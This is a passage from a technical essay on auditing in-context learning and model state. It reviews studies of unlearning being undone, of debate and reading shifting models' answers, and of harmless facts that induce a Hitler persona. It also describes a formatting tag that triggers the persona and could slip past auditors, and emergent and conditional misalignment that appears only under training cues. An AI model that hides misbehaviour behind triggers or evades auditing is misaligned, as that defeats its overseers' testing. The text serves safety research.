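Changing the weights can also weaken a model's ability to learn from its context. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with *circuit breaking*, a form of training that scrambles a model's activations whenever it processes a chosen subject. These models were worse at answering even when given the abstract. Filtering had removed knowledge, and circuit breaking also made the models worse at learning about one subject. An auditor could check for this weakness before release, and it would apply to every later state as long as nobody altered the weights.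 But all the defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract.

A separate problem with unlearning is that the knowledge may never have left the weights. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), changing only the wording of the prompt can recover supposedly removed knowledge.

Agents that keep notes and use search tools make it even harder to judge an unlearning method from the weights. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models with eight billion parameters on facts about 200 invented authors, then applied three unlearning methods to make the models forget 5 per cent of those facts. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones, so a lower score on the forgotten facts is better. They tested each model alone, with a store of notes, with a search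 tool, and with both.

When researchers tested the weights of Qwen3-8B alone, KL minimisation appeared to be the best of three methods for making the model forget facts. It cut the score on the facts the model was meant to forget from 43.6 to 16.8 per cent. In the complete agent, with notes and search, the same weights scored 36.9 per cent, the highest of the three methods.

Lin and colleagues take results like this as a sign that notes can restore what unlearning removed, but they also state that the notes contained no record of the forgotten authors, which makes that doubtful. KL minimisation had damaged the model in general, cutting its score on facts it was supposed to keep from 43.4 to 19.1 per cent. With notes and search, that score rose to 63.0, so the agent may instead have become better at producing answers that resemble the correct ones. The low score on the forgotten facts would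 then partly reflect the general damage. On either explanation, someone who compared the three methods by testing only the weights would have chosen the one that scored worst at forgetting in the complete agent.

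## How far can behaviour change while the weights stay the same?

Researchers can directly measure how much the state affects a large model by asking it a question, letting it read or talk for a while, and asking again. Its weights are the same both times, so a consistent change in its answers must come from the context.

### The same question, asked twice

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ran this test on six models. By a model's "belief" they mean only the answer it states or the action it takes, and they leave its internals to later work. After recording each model's first answers, they filled its context in one of four ways:

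- **Debate:** two models from different developers argued for ten rounds about a question they had answered differently.
- **Persuasion:** one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's answer with a set technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy.
- **Reading:** the model read one of 14 political works, from Burke to Marx, in extracts of up to 80,000 words.
- **Research:** the model searched the web for material about one of those works and took notes.

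The questions for debate and persuasion were moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests. Those for reading and research were 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control. To test actions, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved taking a side. In one, it had to admit or turn away a traveller with missing papers, and a second model judged which position on immigration the decision reflected.

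The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: answers / actions | Reading: answers / actions | Research: answers / actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
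| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

The share of answers GPT-5 changed rose to 72.7 per cent when the persuasion cited facts. The researchers had picked questions on which models disagree, so we shouldn't expect GPT-5 to reverse half its answers to ordinary questions after an argument.

The figures compare each model's later answer with its own first answer, not with its answer after an equally long text about something unrelated, so they include answers that would have changed anyway. The research condition gives a rough idea of how many. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its political answers after research, so the 13.5 per cent after reading is probably a real effect. Its actions changed 9.9 per cent of the time after research and 10.1 per cent after reading, which could easily be noise.

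How much Grok 4 appeared to change depended on the measure. After it read Marx's *Capital*, 27.5 per cent of its support-or-oppose choices changed, but its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 hardly moved on average. After it read Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, 47.1 per cent of its choices changed and its ratings moved by 54.7 points. Geng and colleagues note that the models leaned progressive to begin with, which left them more room to move in a conservative direction.

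Grok 4's change in answers did not depend on a few persuasive passages. On a subset of books and topics, the model had changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the conservative texts. When the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic, the figure stayed at 90 per cent. It was also 90 per cent when they gave the model only those 200 sentences. The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and for the progressive texts were less clear. At least in the Grok 4 case, an operator could not have prevented the shift by removing passages on sensitive topics.

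In debate, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its answers. Under persuasion, both Claude's and GPT-5's answers shifted in the first few rounds, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. A tester who only asked questions would have underestimated how much Claude's actions changed. Geng and colleagues took all their measurements straight after the context built up, so they don't know how long the shifts would last.

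### When does a model switch?

Experiments like these show that context changes behaviour but give no way to predict how much context is needed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for this, which extends the arithmetic of the coin-tossing example, where each head multiplied the odds on one kind of coin by four. Here the odds are between the model answering as a particular persona, such as a narcissist, and answering as its usual self.

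For each of five personas, the researchers had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. They put up to 128 of these into the context with the persona's answers, then asked a new one. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for half, so a model that had just learned to say yes would match the persona only half the time.

They combined this with *activation steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. Their vector was the average difference between activations on the persona's answers and on the opposite ones. Steering also leaves the slow weights alone. The formula for both together is

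log(p / (1 − p)) = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here p is the probability of the persona's answer, N is the number of examples in the context and m is the steering strength. The other four numbers are fitted to the model's behaviour. The model's starting tendency is b, which is well below zero for a persona that training has suppressed. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each example count for less than the one before.

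With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities of the persona's answer:

| Examples in context | 0 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Steering that adds 2 | 2% | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 points and the next 48 raise it by 76. A tester who stopped at 16 would have seen mostly normal behaviour. The switch comes where the right-hand side of the formula is zero, at 6² = 36 examples without steering and 4² = 16 with it.

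On data left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the model's actual behaviour at 0.98, and its predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results. The correlation for Llama-3.1-70B was also 0.98, but the larger model started matching the persona after only a few examples, so it was easier to shift.

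The formula was tested on steering strengths that the fit had not used, but with the same personas, so an auditor who wanted the switch point for a new persona would first have to test the model on that persona. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples and may predict a single conversation poorly. It fitted less closely, at 0.87, for personas that a model already leans towards, such as an interest in science. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

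Bigelow and colleagues infer a model's "belief" from its outputs, while two later papers look for something like it inside the network. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats Llama-3.1-8B's activations as a mixture of persona vectors and takes the proportions of the mixture as the belief. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that beliefs follow smooth paths through a low-dimensional space as a model reads ordinary text, and that altering the activations can change these paths.

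### A persona from a few facts

The personas above came with direct examples of how to behave. More worryingly, narrow, harmless-looking material could change behaviour on subjects it never mentions. Betley and colleagues found something like this in training, which they called *emergent misalignment*. After they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that after common remedies, such as mixing harmless data into the training, models can look fine on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the original training. The weights of those models had changed, and the context only determined whether the effect showed.

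In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether context could cause such generalisation without any change to the weights. The paper is a 2026 forum post and has not been formally reviewed. They put up to 32 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B. Each pair was accurate and innocuous, on topics such as his birthplace or his taste in music, and none identified him on its own. They then asked the model who it was, or about unrelated matters such as what it would do with power, using a separate conversation for each question. Another model scored the replies.

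With no facts in the context, the model behaved as an ordinary assistant. With about six, it answered as Hitler on half the questions about its identity. This share rose along the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues' formula. On the unrelated questions, the model's score for matching good values fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. The post also gives a score of only 20 to 30 with all 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell much less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions contain little for a persona to react to. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90 per cent of the time, but its score on the unrelated questions fell only to between 70 and 80.

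#### A version tied to a tag

In another version, half the examples in the context were facts about Hitler wrapped in a formatting tag, and half were normal assistant answers without the tag. When the test question had the tag, the model answered as Hitler nearly every time. Without the tag, it stayed closer to the usual assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the effect. This shows that the model had picked up from the context which behaviour went with which format, rather than simply responding to tags by behaving badly.

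An auditor who took over such a conversation and asked some questions without the tag might find little wrong. The tag would have had no special effect before the conversation started, so a tester would have had no reason to try it.

#### Where it failed

Facts about other well-known characters also worked, to varying degrees. After 32 facts, 40 to 60 per cent of Llama's replies took on features of US presidents such as Lincoln. Another data set was based on the *Terminator* films, whose robot is a killer in one film and a protector in the next. When the prompt pointed to the first film, about 30 per cent of Llama's replies and over 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's were villainous, compared with 2 to 8 per cent when it pointed to the protector.

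But three data sets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour broadly by fine-tuning on each of them. Berczi and colleagues suspect that context can only bring out a character the model already knows well from its training data, and that a list of cities or dishes doesn't point to one.

They also tried to undo the persona in copies of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the same facts. Putting ordinary assistant answers in the context recovered 68 per cent of the lost score in copies fine-tuned for two rounds, but 14 per cent in copies fine-tuned for five. So the weights limit how far context can move a model, and more training can make that limit much tighter.

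### Playing a part or learning something

One objection to calling any of this learning is that a model that reads 20 facts about someone's life, each phrased as one of the model's own answers, may infer that the user wants an impression of that person and give one. When a reader of the forum post tried to replicate the result, Llama commented on the set-up in its replies and noted that someone seemed to be assembling a profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas brought on by context are "largely role-play".

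In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) describe a split between researchers who liken in-context learning to a general-purpose learning algorithm and those who doubt that models learn even the link between examples and their labels. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that it is learning in the mathematical sense, though it relies heavily on the model's prior knowledge.

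In the example with two kinds of coin, a trained predictor uses the tosses only to work out which kind it has. If the coin could have any bias, the predictor has to estimate the bias from the tosses, and that number was never in its weights. Role-play is like the first case. The model learns from the context which character to play, but everything the character says and values came from training.

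#### Why an auditor should care which it is

A model's actions affect people in the same way whether or not it is playing a role. If a model turns away a traveller while playing a strict border official, the traveller has still been turned away, so an auditor can't dismiss a harmful action just because the model was in character.

If context only selects among personas that training put into the weights, testers can look for the dangerous ones before release. Berczi and colleagues propose counting how many harmless facts it takes to bring out a harmful persona and using that count as a safety test. This would take a long time, since testers would have to think of each persona and try it, but it is possible in principle. But if context can put content into the state that isn't in the weights, no list of personas made before release can cover it.

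The two cases would also differ in the model's internal representations. A model that is acting might still represent the character's false claims as false, and a monitor could detect the mismatch with what the model says. If the model had come to treat the claims as true, there would be no mismatch.

#### Evidence that can separate them

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for that mismatch in Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of their 15 personas were historical people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's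 activations whether a statement is true, and compared its scores with and without the persona.

With 32 biographical facts in the context, the model took on the persona's identity 50.4 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for famous figures and zero for obscure ones. This fits the idea that context retrieves characters already in the weights, but the test is biased towards that result. The facts never name the person and the questions ask for a name, so a model that didn't recognise the person had little chance of passing, whatever else it had learned from the facts.

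The probe scores dropped slightly for every kind of statement, but least for falsehoods the persona would have believed. Equally long lists of neutral facts, or facts shuffled between personas, did not produce this pattern, so the length of the context wasn't the cause. The persona's false beliefs still scored close to other false statements and well below true ones.

The researchers also tested behaviour by having the model assert one of the persona's false beliefs, telling it that many experts disagreed, and recording whether it stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it. Models fine-tuned on a persona stood by its false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for claims that were true both then and now. Facts in the context produced even less commitment than fine-tuning. Models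 with emergent misalignment stood by their false claims 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. The persona models often backed down but stayed in character.

This is good evidence that personas brought on by context are mostly performance. But it depends partly on the probe, which may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. Probe readings can also flip during a conversation. The result covers only claims that contradict what the model learned in training, so it doesn't show that models never take anything new from context.

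The best test of this is to put information in the context that the weights can't already contain. Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news, so that Llama-3.1-8B had to work out the new meanings from examples. It learned to use the swapped labels, though this took many more examples than the personas had. The new meanings were arbitrary, so they could hardly have come from a stock character. The slot machine agents are an even clearer case, because their weights could not contain any information about which machine was paying.

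Nobody has yet run these tests on the shifts that Geng and colleagues measured. When GPT-5 changes its answer after ten rounds of debate, it may have found an argument convincing, or it may be continuing a conversation in which a concession is likely to come next. The result with the blanked-out sentences doesn't settle this, because Grok 4 could have picked up the voice of a conservative book, or the book could have repeated its argument so often that losing 200 sentences made little difference. A follow-up could have the model argue its way to a new position, then test whether it applies that position to cases the debate never touched and keeps it when a new user pushes back. It would need a matching control run with a debate on a different topic.

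## Can the state be turned into weights and audited as weights?

Tools for auditing weights, such as checksums and version comparisons, would also work on lifetime learning if someone could convert it into weights. Linear attention can be rewritten algebraically as a fast weight matrix, which suggests that this might be possible. Researchers have tried several kinds of conversion, mostly to save computing time rather than to help auditors.

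### Saving a prompt as a bias

Suppose an operator wants to change the weights of a linear-attention model so that it behaves the same way without a prompt as it does with one. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows why changing W_K and W_V, the slow weights that produce keys and values, fails to do this.

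After the prompt and some new text, the layer's matrix is the sum of v kᵀ over both. The changed W_K and W_V would have to produce that total from the new text alone, whatever the text was. If every token vector in the new text were zero, its keys, values and sum would also be zero. The total would still have to include the prompt's contribution, so no choice of W_K and W_V works unless that contribution is zero. Chen and colleagues looked for extra assumptions that would make this work and found none likely to hold in practice.

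They solve the problem by adding a parameter that the layer doesn't normally have, a *bias* matrix B:

y_t = (B + W_t) q_t

The operator sets B to the sum of v kᵀ over the prompt's tokens. In the two-by-two example, a prompt of the first two tokens gives B = [3, 0; 1, 2]. The layer then returns (3, 1) for the key (1, 0) before it has read any tokens. In a deep network, the operator runs the prompt through once and saves a B at every attention layer. The other parts of the network process each token separately, so they need no change.

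The method relies on three assumptions:

- Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Otherwise later text would alter the prompt's own keys and values, and the saved B would be wrong.
- The model encodes how far apart tokens are rather than their absolute positions. This is mainly a convenience, since it lets the operator shift the saved keys by the length of the prompt.
- Any normaliser splits into a part from the prompt and a part from the new text. The operator saves the prompt's part as a second bias.

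Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on random prompts with linear-attention models of five sizes. The converted models' raw output scores differed from the originals' by between 3 parts in 10 million and 4 parts in a million, which is rounding error. They then trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which each of five trigger letters is always followed by the same partner. The partner is chosen at random for each sequence, so the model can learn it only from the context. The original model predicted the partner 99.95 per cent of the time with the prompt and 2.23 per cent without it, which is close to guessing among 52 letters. The converted model scored 99.95 per cent without the prompt.

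The result was much weaker on GPT-2, an ordinary softmax transformer. Chen and colleagues had to approximate the softmax with a finite feature map to build the biases. Removing the prompt changed GPT-2's output scores by 16.56 per cent, and adding the biases reduced the difference to 9.17 per cent. In one example, the prompt stated where Bill Gates was born, and the model had to continue "He is the CEO of". The converted model answered Microsoft, while the original model, without the prompt, made up a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate version may not be good enough for real applications.

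They also point out that adding B is equivalent to starting the layer's recurrent state at B instead of zero, so an auditor inspecting B is inspecting the state itself, saved in a different file. For a delta-rule layer, only the version with a changed starting state works, because later tokens have to be able to correct what the prompt stored. The "parameter" would therefore start changing as soon as the model read something new.

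### A different weight change for every token

For softmax transformers there is an exact identity of another kind, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning without training*. In each transformer layer, attention passes a vector to a feed-forward network, whose first step multiplies the vector by a matrix of slow weights, W. Suppose that for the current token this vector is a without the prompt and a + d with it. The network then computes W(a + d). The same result comes from leaving the vector at a and changing the matrix:

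W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / |a|²) a

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives W a plus W d times aᵀa / |a|². That fraction equals one, so the total is W a + W d. The added matrix is a single outer product, which makes it a *rank-one* change. Dherin and colleagues prove that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change that satisfies the equation, and that it leaves W's effect on every direction orthogonal to a unchanged.

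Because of that last property, the change can't serve as a fixed set of weights. Let W be [1, 2; 0, 1], and suppose the prompt shifts one token's vector from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The correct output is (3, 1), and the formula produces it with the change [2, 0; 1, 0]. Now suppose the same prompt shifts another token's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The output should again be (3, 1), but the first token's change multiplied by this vector is zero, so the layer returns (2, 1), the same output as without the prompt. This token needs a different change, [0, 1; 0, 0].

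Adding the two changes together would handle both tokens, but the combined matrix also determines the result for every other vector. For a third token at (1, 1), it is right only if the prompt shifts that token by exactly the sum of the first two shifts. With linear attention, the shift d equals the prompt's fast weight matrix times the token's query. That matrix is the same for every token, which is why Chen and colleagues could save it. Softmax attention has no such matrix of finite size.

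#### What the experiments show

Dherin and colleagues checked the identity in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the layer outputs agreed to about one part in a million. (With residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the conversion also requires changing a bias vector.) They then compared the implied weight changes with those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions.

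The comparison is more informative than the identity, which holds for any weights, including random ones. The existence of such a weight change is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything. The fact that the changes can be written as gradient descent isn't evidence of this either, because any series of additive changes can be written that way for a suitable loss, as the researchers acknowledge. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the identity still held, but the changes no longer stabilized as examples accumulated.

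In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the identity to the layer designs of current open models. They asked Gemma 3, a Google model, to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot, and recomputed the weight changes before every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the model with changed weights and no prompt picked the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. In a common 16-bit format, 87.5 per cent of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100 per cent.

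An auditor would gain little from these weight changes, because computing them requires running the model with the prompt and recording the activations the auditor was trying to avoid reading. Infinitely many other changes would produce the same output, and in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the prompt's whole effect. Goldwaser and colleagues chose small changes spread over all the layers, so a large change in layer 20 might reflect that choice as much as anything about the model. The researchers also caution that a transformer need not be running the learning algorithm their equations describe.

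### Settling for one fixed change

A fixed change that is roughly right for most tokens would be more useful. Dherin and colleagues looked for one by computing the exact changes for a set of sample tokens and fitting a single matrix to them by least squares. In a one-layer transformer on regression tasks, a matrix fitted to a few tokens worked poorly on new ones. With more sample tokens, up to 100, the output approached that of the model with its prompt. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops the idea for language models, averaging the shifts over representative examples to get a fixed vector and adding up rank-one terms to get a fixed matrix. How well either reproduces the prompt's effect depends on how closely the examples resemble what users ask later.

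Another approach is to train a second network to write the weights. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, do this at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. A *LoRA adapter* is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of a model's weight matrices. Their system converts a document into such adapters:

1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the system records its activations at every layer.
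2. A second network of 309 million parameters, the *hypernetwork*, turns each layer's activations into an adapter for that layer.
3. The model answers questions with the adapters attached and without the document.

The hypernetwork is trained to write adapters that make the model give the same answers it gives with the document in its context. This setup resembles Schmidhuber's parking network, except that the hypernetwork takes state as its input. For Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters, the hypernetwork writes the adapters in a fraction of a second, after a one-off training run of five days on eight GPUs.

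The conversion loses information, though. Charakorn and colleagues compared a model's answers when it used an adapter with its answers when it read the document, scoring both by word overlap with the correct answers. With the adapters, the model reached 82.5 per cent of its document-reading score on short passages from the SQuAD benchmark, and about 85, 54 and 48 per cent on three sets of questions about longer documents. On the last set, an auditor who examined only the adapter would be missing information that the model needed to score about twice as high.

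The adapters also affect the model in ways that the document doesn't explain. The researchers generated one from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model the SQuAD questions without their passages. It scored 20.1 per cent with the sentence in its prompt and 9.6 per cent with the adapter instead. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork, which saw only questions about the document in training, learned to treat every later question as being about it. A slower method, which trains an adapter separately for each document, did not cause this drop.

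Researchers have now applied similar methods to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) converts documents of up to 4,096 tokens into adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Given the true text before each token, the model predicted 84.9 per cent of a document's tokens correctly with the adapter. It predicted about 63 per cent correctly without one, because much of any text is predictable. The researchers have yet to measure accuracy on real tasks.

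### What an auditor gets from the conversion

For softmax transformers, each method gives up either exactness or a fixed set of weights:

| Method | Works on | Matches the model with its prompt | One change for all later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added bias | Linear attention | Exactly, apart from rounding | Yes |
| Added bias with approximated softmax | Softmax transformers | Roughly | Yes |
| Rank-one change | Linear or softmax attention | Exactly, apart from rounding | No |
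| Fitted matrix or generated adapter | Softmax transformers | Roughly | Yes |

An operator could get both by saving the key-value cache and calling it a parameter, but that would only rename the cache, as it does with B.

A fixed object still has practical uses. An operator can save it, compute a checksum for it and later confirm that a copy of the model is using the approved version. Chen and colleagues put the size of their biases at about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. Comparison also becomes possible. If the two slot machine agents stored their experience in this form, subtracting one set of converted weights from the other would no longer give zero. If every bias matched, the auditor would know that the two copies would respond identically to the same later text. (With adapters, the auditor has to compare the products of the thin matrices, because different pairs can have the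 same product.)

Deleting the object restores the original model. Removing only part of it is normally as hard as removing one sentence from a fast weight matrix, but Doc-to-LoRA is an exception. It splits a long document into chunks of about 8,000 tokens, processes each chunk independently, and adds the resulting adapters together to get the total weight change. An operator who kept the adapters separate could drop one, and the rest would add up to exactly the adapter that the remaining chunks would have produced.

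None of this reveals what the model has learned. Comparing the two agents' converted weights would show that they had different experiences, but the auditor couldn't tell that one preferred machine A without already knowing which numbers counted wins. The auditor could compare activations, as with the fine-tuned models, without any conversion, because the model can run from a saved state. Charakorn and colleagues mention using their adapters to study how weights store information, but only as future work.

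When state is turned into weights, the readable version is usually the text used to produce them. *vSFT* (2026) describes an agent that updates its weights in response to a supervisor's written feedback. The system can store and edit its adapters as natural language and convert them to LoRAs only when needed. A reviewer could read the stored text, but a hypernetwork that behaves like Doc-to-LoRA's might still add effects that aren't described there.

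## Can the stored content be read?

The numbers in a state are unlabeled, whether or not someone converts the state into weights, so an auditor has to translate them into terms a person can understand. The most direct attempt to do this for a fast weight matrix is WriteSAE, which Young released in May 2026. It adapts a tool researchers already use on ordinary activations.

### Components shaped like a write

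Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each input vector from a few *components*, which are vectors in a learned dictionary. It computes a coefficient for every component, sets all but a few coefficients to zero, and adds up the components weighted by their coefficients. Training reduces the difference between this sum and the input. Researchers then look at the texts in which a component is active. If those texts have something in common, such as a mention of a bridge, they take that as the component's meaning.

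A fast weight matrix can be turned into a vector by laying its rows end to end. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model Young studied most, each head of a matrix layer stores 128 × 128 numbers, so the vector and each of its components have 16,384 entries. Such components can rebuild the matrix well without matching anything the model does. Each write is a single outer product, but a component can be any 128 × 128 matrix and may mix up to 128 writes. In the two-by-two example, [3, 0; 1, 2] could be a single component even though two tokens wrote it, and an inspector couldn't substitute it for either write.

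WriteSAE requires every component to be an outer product, as each write is, so a component takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Compared with flattened components, this restriction increased the error in rebuilding the matrix by up to 8 per cent in layers 1 and 9, and by 75 per cent in layer 17.

Young trained the components on matrices that built up in the model as it read 5,000 web passages. In the head Young examined most closely, the dictionary had 2,048 components, but only 316 were ever active on held-out text. Of these, 222 pointed partly in the same direction as the model's own writes, and the other 94 hardly did.

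Some of the components have recognisable triggers. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another on parts of names that have just appeared. These triggers indicate the kind of text the model is storing, so an inspector who saw the second component active would know that part of a name had gone into memory, but not whose name it was.

### Replacing one write

A component with a plausible label may still have nothing to do with how the model works. Young therefore tested whether components could do the job of real writes:

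1. Find a token at which at least one component is active, and take the one with the largest coefficient.
2. Subtract the model's own write for that token from the matrix, and add the component, scaled by its coefficient.
3. Let the model continue, and measure how far its next-token probabilities have moved from those of the unaltered model, using KL divergence.
4. Do the same with the write deleted and nothing in its place, and again with a random outer product in its place.

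The table gives the median shift in one head from each of three layers. Lower is better.

| Layer | Positions tested | Learned component | Write deleted | Random component | Component beat deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

At 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions, the learned component came closer to the original output than deletion did. The random component usually did worse than deletion, so the component's direction matters. Fifteen of the 16 heads in layer 9 had active components, and their success rate averaged 89 per cent, so the result wasn't limited to the head Young had picked.

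Deletion is a weak baseline, however. With the learned component in place, the model's most likely next token still changed in about 40 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 70 per cent after deletion. The component therefore recovers a good part of what the write did, but not all of it.

It is odd that deleting just one of this head's writes shifts the output this much, because another of Young's results suggests that the head's writes matter little to prediction overall. Across 20 passages, deleting every write at which one of the 222 aligned components was active raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token, while random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226.

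#### Predicting what a component does

Young also derived a formula for how much a small added component changes the model's score for a given token later on. It multiplies three numbers:

- the fraction of the component that survives the decay gates between the write and the read
- the match between the component's key part and the later query
- the match between its value part and the vector that the model uses to score the token

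If 0.37 of the component survives and the two matches are 0.5 and 2, the token's score rises by 0.37 for each unit of the component added. The formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.98).

That figure makes the formula look better than it is. According to the main text, the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix explains that Young estimated the first factor numerically, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, component and token. The fit also covers only the model's leading candidates for the next token. For the fiftieth candidate, R² was about 0.05.

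A tougher test used the formula to choose the write that should raise a given token's score. The score moved in the right direction in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change were only weakly correlated (0.16). An inspector could therefore use the formula to guess the direction of a write's effect, but not to reliably predict its size.

The formula does work for altering the memory. Young took tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th for the next word, and wrote the recommended direction into three consecutive positions at three times the normal strength. These tokens then appeared in every continuation, compared with a third of continuations without the edit. Tokens unrelated to the context never appeared, whatever the strength.

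### Where the components fail

Young trained the autoencoder several times on the same data from different random starting points. Under 1 per cent of components recurred from one run to the next, though the number in each class varied by only 4 to 12 per cent. An auditor who trained the autoencoder twice would therefore get similar class totals but two almost entirely different lists of what the memory contains.

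The method also transfers unevenly to other models. In the table, *alignment* is the median cosine between the components and the model's own writes. A cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Each row describes a single head.

| Model | Alignment | Component beat deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.085 | no figure |
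| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 0.180 | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.058 | 88.1% |

A success rate near 50 per cent means that inserting the component was no better than inserting nothing. (An appendix says that components beat deletion more than 89 per cent of the time across the whole range of Qwen sizes, which contradicts the 48 per cent that Young reports for the 4B model.)

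Alignment fell steadily as the Qwen models grew, but that may matter less than it seems, because Mamba-2 passes the replacement test with the lowest alignment and DeltaNet fails it with nearly perfect alignment. The 4B model's failure is more worrying, because its autoencoder rebuilt the matrix with about a quarter of the error of the 0.8B model's. An auditor who relied on reconstruction error, which the autoencoders are trained to reduce, would have judged the 4B dictionary the better of the two.

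The components are trained on matrices that many tokens have written to, but the test uses them to replace single writes. DeltaNet has no decay, so old writes pile up, and one direction accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in its state. Young plausibly suggests that the components learned this accumulated direction instead of what any particular token had added, which would explain the DeltaNet failure. Gated DeltaNet's decay keeps the matrix closer to its recent writes.

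It is also unclear how much the components' special shape contributed to the main result. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened matrix from Qwen3.5-0.8B and kept only the strongest rank-one part of its reconstruction at each position. That part beat deletion 91.36 per cent of the time, against 91.25 per cent for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better in the same comparison, with 82.85 per cent against 76.30.

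### From one write to the whole memory

A successful replacement shows that a component can partly replace one write at one position while the rest of the memory is unchanged. This is evidence that the component captures something the model uses, but it is far from enough to tell us what the memory contains.

Even a perfect reading of one write doesn't reveal what the memory will return, because other writes with overlapping keys change the result, as the third token's write did in the plain-sum example. To predict the output, an inspector would also need all of those writes, or the matrix itself and the right key.

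A text of 4,000 tokens also produces 64,000 writes in one 16-head layer. Showing that each write can be replaced separately with a small error doesn't show that they can all be replaced together, since the errors might add up. When Young substituted components in all 16 heads of layer 9 at once, the model's perplexity rose by only 0.76 per cent. This is encouraging, but perplexity is a poor measure of what a memory holds, as the comparison between DeltaNet and a transformer showed. A direct test would put facts in the context, replace the whole state with the sum of its components, and ask the model to recall the facts.

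Finding a component for some subject is good evidence that the model has stored something related to it, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the dictionary may lack one or the content may be in another head or layer.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

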